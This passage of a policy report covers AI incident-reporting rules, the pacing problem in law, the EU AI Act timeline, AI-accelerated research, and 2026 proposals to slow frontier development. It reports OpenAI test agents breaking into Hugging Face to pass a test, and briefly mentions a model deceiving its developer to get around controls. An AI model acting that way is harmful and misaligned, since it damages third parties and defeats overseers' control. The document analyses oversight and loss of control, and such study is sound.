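| European Union's AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, when the developer learns that its model was involved | In force |

If all three reporting deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. OpenAI made a public disclosure on 21 July, before any of these dates. But Hugging Face had ended the break-in on 13 July, so even a duty to report instantly would have produced the first report a week too late to help stop it.

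A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, because the company that searches hardest finds the most and takes on the most deadlines. If Anthropic had never scanned its 141,000 transcripts, it would have had nothing to report.

Lawmakers could fix part of this by requiring developers to search their transcripts regularly. If a developer had to scan every transcript weekly, assess anything suspicious within a day and report it within three more days, the authorities would hear of an incident at most 11 days after it happened.

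7 days + 1 day + 3 days = 11 days

Under such a rule, Australia could have heard about the Medicare portal roughly two months sooner, if someone had recognised what the scan found. OpenAI's team saw the activity in May but did not understand what it meant, so the law would also need to require companies to pass unexplained findings to someone outside the team.

Existing laws may not cover some of these incidents. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers in Europe argue the AI Act doesn't apply to this kind of testing because of its research exemption.

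### Whether limited damage is reassuring

The developers say these incidents did little lasting harm. OpenAI says the July attack did not affect its products or its customers' data, and Anthropic called the impact of its own cases minimal. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models, though the intruders obtained passwords and some internal data.

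Disclosure has also led to better safeguards. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and invited outside investigators. Its announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is evidence that publishing one company's failure can help another find its own.

Critics reply that the damage was limited in large part because the agents were trying to pass a test, and that agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done much more. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that nobody can count on future incidents being as mild. The UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people could control more capable ones, although it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

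Another criticism, made by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, is that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary legal liability. The disagreement is narrower than their title suggests, since the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But the timeline supports their emphasis on corporate responsibility. OpenAI could have monitored these tests with software it already had, and its staff could have told one another what they had seen.

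California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court agrees, companies will have a reason to look for early signs even when no reporting period has begun.

The lawsuit could also make companies more reluctant to let outsiders in. METR's investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting them had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. If the law required companies to admit independent investigators after a serious incident, investigators would depend less on a company's goodwill.

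## Rapid technological change: when laws and reviews take longer than development

Even if AI developers reported every incident within days, lawmakers would usually need years to change the rules. Almost four years passed between the European Union's proposal for an AI Act and the date its first duties applied. That may be fast enough for a technology that changes slowly, but some researchers expect AI to speed up science and engineering so much that a century's worth of new technology arrives within ten years.

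### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine that every discovery and invention made between 1925 and 2025 had instead been made in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

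MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if technology advanced ten times faster, people would not think, talk or learn any faster, and election cycles and parliamentary timetables would not speed up either. If people did speed up tenfold, the same events would simply happen sooner. They compare the situation to one in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day.

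The example of a 31-hour Cuban missile crisis is probably misleading. The length of the real crisis depended on how fast Soviet crews could build missile sites, ships could cross the Atlantic and embassies could send letters, and faster invention would not speed up all of these tenfold. It would more reliably shorten the time between one new problem and the next. Suppose a legislature can deal properly with two major new technologies a year. If one arrives each year, it can keep up. If ten arrive each year, it falls behind by eight a year, and after a decade 80 are waiting, even though it handles each one as quickly as before.

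### Why AI might set that pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year, or less than 50 per cent in a decade. They estimate that each year the computing power available for running AI models grows by a factor of 2.5, while the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of about ten.

2.5 × 10 = 25 times as much AI research effort each year

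Growth in AI research effort has little effect on total research while AI contributes much less than people do. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe that pace as about 600 times faster than human growth, comparing annual increases of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Measured by doublings, AI is only about 80 times faster, because its research effort would double 4.6 times a year and human effort once in about 18 years.

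Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

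Their conclusion assumes that AI will collectively match human researchers, which they expect within two decades and perhaps within one. It also assumes that the growth will last, that thinking can make up for much of the shortage of laboratory work, and that governments will not agree to slow AI down. They give roughly even odds to a runaway loop in which AI keeps improving its own software. This would speed up progress further, but the conservative scenario does not depend on it.

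Whether the growth meets the requirement depends on how long it lasts. If effort grew fivefold each year, it would multiply about 3,000 times in five years, which is not enough, but after ten years it would exceed the requirement a thousand times over.

### What could slow it down

Physical experiments are the most obvious limit, since patients in a drug trial do not recover faster just because a computer designed the drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that medicine and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. But they argue that slow fields do not hold back the average pace of progress, and that researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment far more carefully.

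This answer describes the average well, but regulators usually deal with one field. A medicines agency might notice only a modest change, while a software agency faces a new problem every few weeks.

People may also take a long time to adopt new technology. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about four decades after the first central power stations opened in the 1880s to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Slow adoption gives lawmakers time when a technology does harm only after millions of people use it, but almost none when a single laboratory or small group could do the damage, for example with a new kind of weapon.

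### Mixed evidence from 2026

AI has been improving faster, though no measurement shows anything close to a tenfold acceleration. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check an answer during training.

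It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was slightly above the existing trend at a 50 per cent success rate, but well within the margin of error.

AI companies have given different accounts since then. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had not seen its progress speed up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

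DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit the next month. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in both better models and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. He did not say that the process could run without people.

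Some of the disagreement may arise because the statements describe different things. A company can release models more often without their abilities growing faster. But the statements also give different explanations for the recent gains, and test scores cannot show which is right. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether oversight keeps pace. These measurements would be much more useful to a regulator than a chief executive's impression.

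### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Lawmakers had trouble keeping up with technology long before AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the easiest time to act has passed, and so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

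Leaded petrol shows both how the dilemma works and where it is too simple. American companies began selling it in 1923, and carmakers then designed engines around it. The United States did not completely ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Yet public health experts had warned of lead poisoning in the 1920s, but officials lacked evidence strong enough to overcome the industry's objections.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply. AI developers can follow this advice by releasing a model to a few customers first or keeping the ability to withdraw it. They lose that ability if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall every copy.

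Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between fast technology and slow law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello.

The comparison understates how well existing law can cover new technologies. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and courts can apply old rules on negligence to new products. The pacing problem is most serious when a law names a particular technology, sets a technical threshold or depends on an agency that does not yet exist.

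### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal mostly regulated AI by its use, such as screening job applicants, and contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could finish.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
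| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first duties apply, including bans on some uses | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for many high-risk uses apply | 79 |
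| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply | 87 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment to the Act postponed the last two dates. The amendment took effect only six days before 2 August 2026, when the duties for many high-risk uses had been due. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

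The current growth of Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how far AI could advance while Europe writes another law as quickly as it wrote the last one.

45 months × 14 points a year ÷ 12 = 52.5 points

That is about twelve times the difference between OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024 and its o3 model of April 2025. The 16-month postponement alone corresponds to about 19 points. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would double more than six times in 45 months, from one hour to about 86 hours.

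Some of the Act's duties, such as a ban on manipulating vulnerable people, make as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one, so neither figure measures how outdated the Act would be. The growth matters more for duties that rely on technical tests, which may miss what a newer model can do.

The amendment also suggests that European law does not have to take four years. It took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, and it added a ban on AI "nudification" apps. The ban began to apply in December 2026. Lawmakers can evidently move quickly on a narrow question when they agree, though delaying a duty or banning one unpopular product is much easier than writing a complete law.

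### Using AI to deliberate faster

AI could also speed up lawmaking. Suppose a law takes 12 months of research and drafting and 24 months of hearings, negotiations and time for companies to prepare. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to about 25, and it can't fall below 24 unless the other steps also get shorter.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advice to help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people can make good decisions. Officials may also distrust the best systems, or be unable to use them because of purchasing rules or data privacy concerns. Governments can deal with these obstacles now rather than discover them during an emergency.

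### Deciding what can wait

Preparing early wastes effort if better tools will soon make the problem easy. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that expanding the manual search for new drugs makes little sense if AI is about to do it much better. They also expect some technologies, such as nanotechnology, to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait.

Some people would apply the same reasoning to almost everything, and have researchers concentrate on making very capable AI safe and then ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before that AI can help. For example, someone might use a moderately capable AI to seize control of a government, and would then own the later systems.

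Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won a race. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of building the most powerful AI first and gaining complete dominance. It may prefer an agreement that guarantees it 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources. Its expected share is the same, but the agreement removes the risk of getting nothing. The winner would have little reason to share, so governments have to make such an agreement while the outcome is still uncertain.

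Knowing what to prepare for is difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even careful forecasters in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main developments. It is therefore safer to train officials and settle who will decide in an emergency than to write detailed rules for a technology nobody has built.

### Promises that take effect later

A conditional commitment lets people agree on a costly step before they have to take it. For example, Google DeepMind has set an alert threshold for AI's ability to do AI research, slightly below the level it considers critical. According to FutureSearch, crossing the threshold triggers an internal assessment and response, but the company does not necessarily have to tell the public. This ensures that somebody reviews the problem, but it leaves the hardest decision, whether to stop, until later, when stopping may be most expensive.

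Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding limits on training and release should take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed, just as many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Suppose each of five companies would accept a three-month pause if at least three others did the same, but none wants to go first. If the contract binds nobody until four have signed, the first company can sign without falling behind.

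The fifth company could keep working during the pause and overtake the others. Requiring all five signatures would prevent this, but would give each company a veto.

### Rules that can change or expire

Legislatures can save time by setting a goal and letting a regulator update the details. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this figure without a new law, and Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

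A fixed threshold for training computation would soon become a poor guide to a model's ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years developers could match a model that was once at the threshold using about 1/81 of the computation.

10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ calculations

Delegation works only if the regulator has enough expertise and clear authority. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Congress would therefore need to state plainly which thresholds an agency may change.

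A sunset clause makes a law expire unless lawmakers renew it, which forces them to reconsider a rule they wrote in a hurry, though they may still leave it unchanged. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful law can also lapse by accident. An American law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks expired during a political deadlock in autumn 2025, and Congress did not restore it until November. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by scheduling the renewal vote months before the expiry date.

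### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish two durations for every new generation of their most advanced systems. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review, the content of which the team defined in advance. The review should establish what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

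Suppose a company builds a new system every 90 days, and one team needs 120 days to check each of them.

| Generation | Ready on day | Review finished on day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 210 | 120 days |
| 2 | 180 | 330 | 150 days |
| 3 | 270 | 450 | 180 days |
| 4 | 360 | 570 | 210 days |

By the time the team finishes reviewing the fourth generation, the company has built two more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They are concerned with whether a company goes ahead before anyone has dealt with the important findings about its previous system, and do not claim that checking must always be faster than building.

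A second review team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still end 120 days after the system was ready, so the company would start training the next generation without knowing the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want each company to publish a rule stating what must be finished before the next important step. If this company had to finish each review before training the next generation, each generation would take 210 days instead of 90.

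The rule is the strongest part of the proposal and also the most burdensome. A company can publish the two times on its own without slowing down, but a binding rule would put it at a disadvantage if its rivals had no such rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave binding rules to a later contract.

Companies could also manipulate the figures by starting to count development time late or by defining the review too narrowly. Under the proposal, an outside supervisor would eventually measure both development and review time and keep the original records. Even accurate figures would not prove that a system was safe, because a long review can still be done badly.

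### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies had expressed support. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to take the same first step as Anthropic, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed more work.

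Amodei saw little point in pausing AI development in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and he was alarmed by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

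His plan begins with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own.

In November, Anthropic took two further steps that did slow its own work. It delayed the main training of its next models from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

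The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A calculation of the effect of the wait's length assumes that each generation depends on the previous one and that no useful work happens during the wait.

| Time to build | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
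|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 |

A 14-day wait has little effect when each generation takes months to build. It becomes a real limit only if AI makes building very fast. Even if building were instant, the wait would cap development at 26 generations a year. That fits Amodei's stated aim of preventing runaway acceleration, but 26 generations would still be far too many for the reviewers in the previous example. Staff can also keep using older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than the table shows.

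### Competition and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to rivals. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even Anthropic's six-week delay could matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point to investors, and cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. A company with such commitments needs revenue from new models to pay for them.

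Competing companies that agree to slow down by holding back their products may break antitrust law. Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

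An antitrust exemption could help companies share warnings, but they could also use it as cover to protect their profits. Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that sets the pace of development for every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

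In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slower pace. A slowdown harms the leading company least. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

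### Proposed US laws

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It also asks for a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

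Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major AI proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
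| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still training and testing the agents. Evaluators inside the company might have recognised the early signs if they had access to the test records and authority to stop a run. The SAFE AI Act therefore comes closest to the kind of oversight needed in the 2026 incidents. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and at the current rate the best AI models would gain another 21 points on Epoch AI's index in that time.

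### The danger of acting too early

Laws written early in a technology's development can outlast the reasons for them. In 1865, when self-propelled road vehicles were mostly heavy steam engines, Britain required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each one. Parliament relaxed the rules in stages but still required someone to walk ahead of light motor vehicles until 1896. A limit on AI research that makes sense in 2026 could similarly delay useful medicines in the 2030s.

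Emergency powers can also concentrate control. An official who can block any model could favour friendly companies or reserve the best systems for the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a company or country with a temporary lead might use its influence over regulation to make that lead permanent. Even without bad intentions, the fixed costs of compliance burden small developers more than large ones.

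Some kinds of slowdown would widen the gap between the models that AI companies can use and those the public can use. A law would do this if it delayed the release of new models but not their use inside companies. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. That may prevent harm, but a long pause would also widen the gap. Limits on training would not, because nobody would have the new model.

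Delay also has consequences, because companies already make decisions about AI that governments may find hard to reverse. The better answer to the objection is to keep emergency powers narrow and brief. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal and a published reason for every override. For example, a regulator might be able to halt a training run for 14 days on its own authority but need an independent panel's approval to extend the halt. The panel would have time to examine the evidence before training resumed, and a mistaken stop would delay the company by two weeks.
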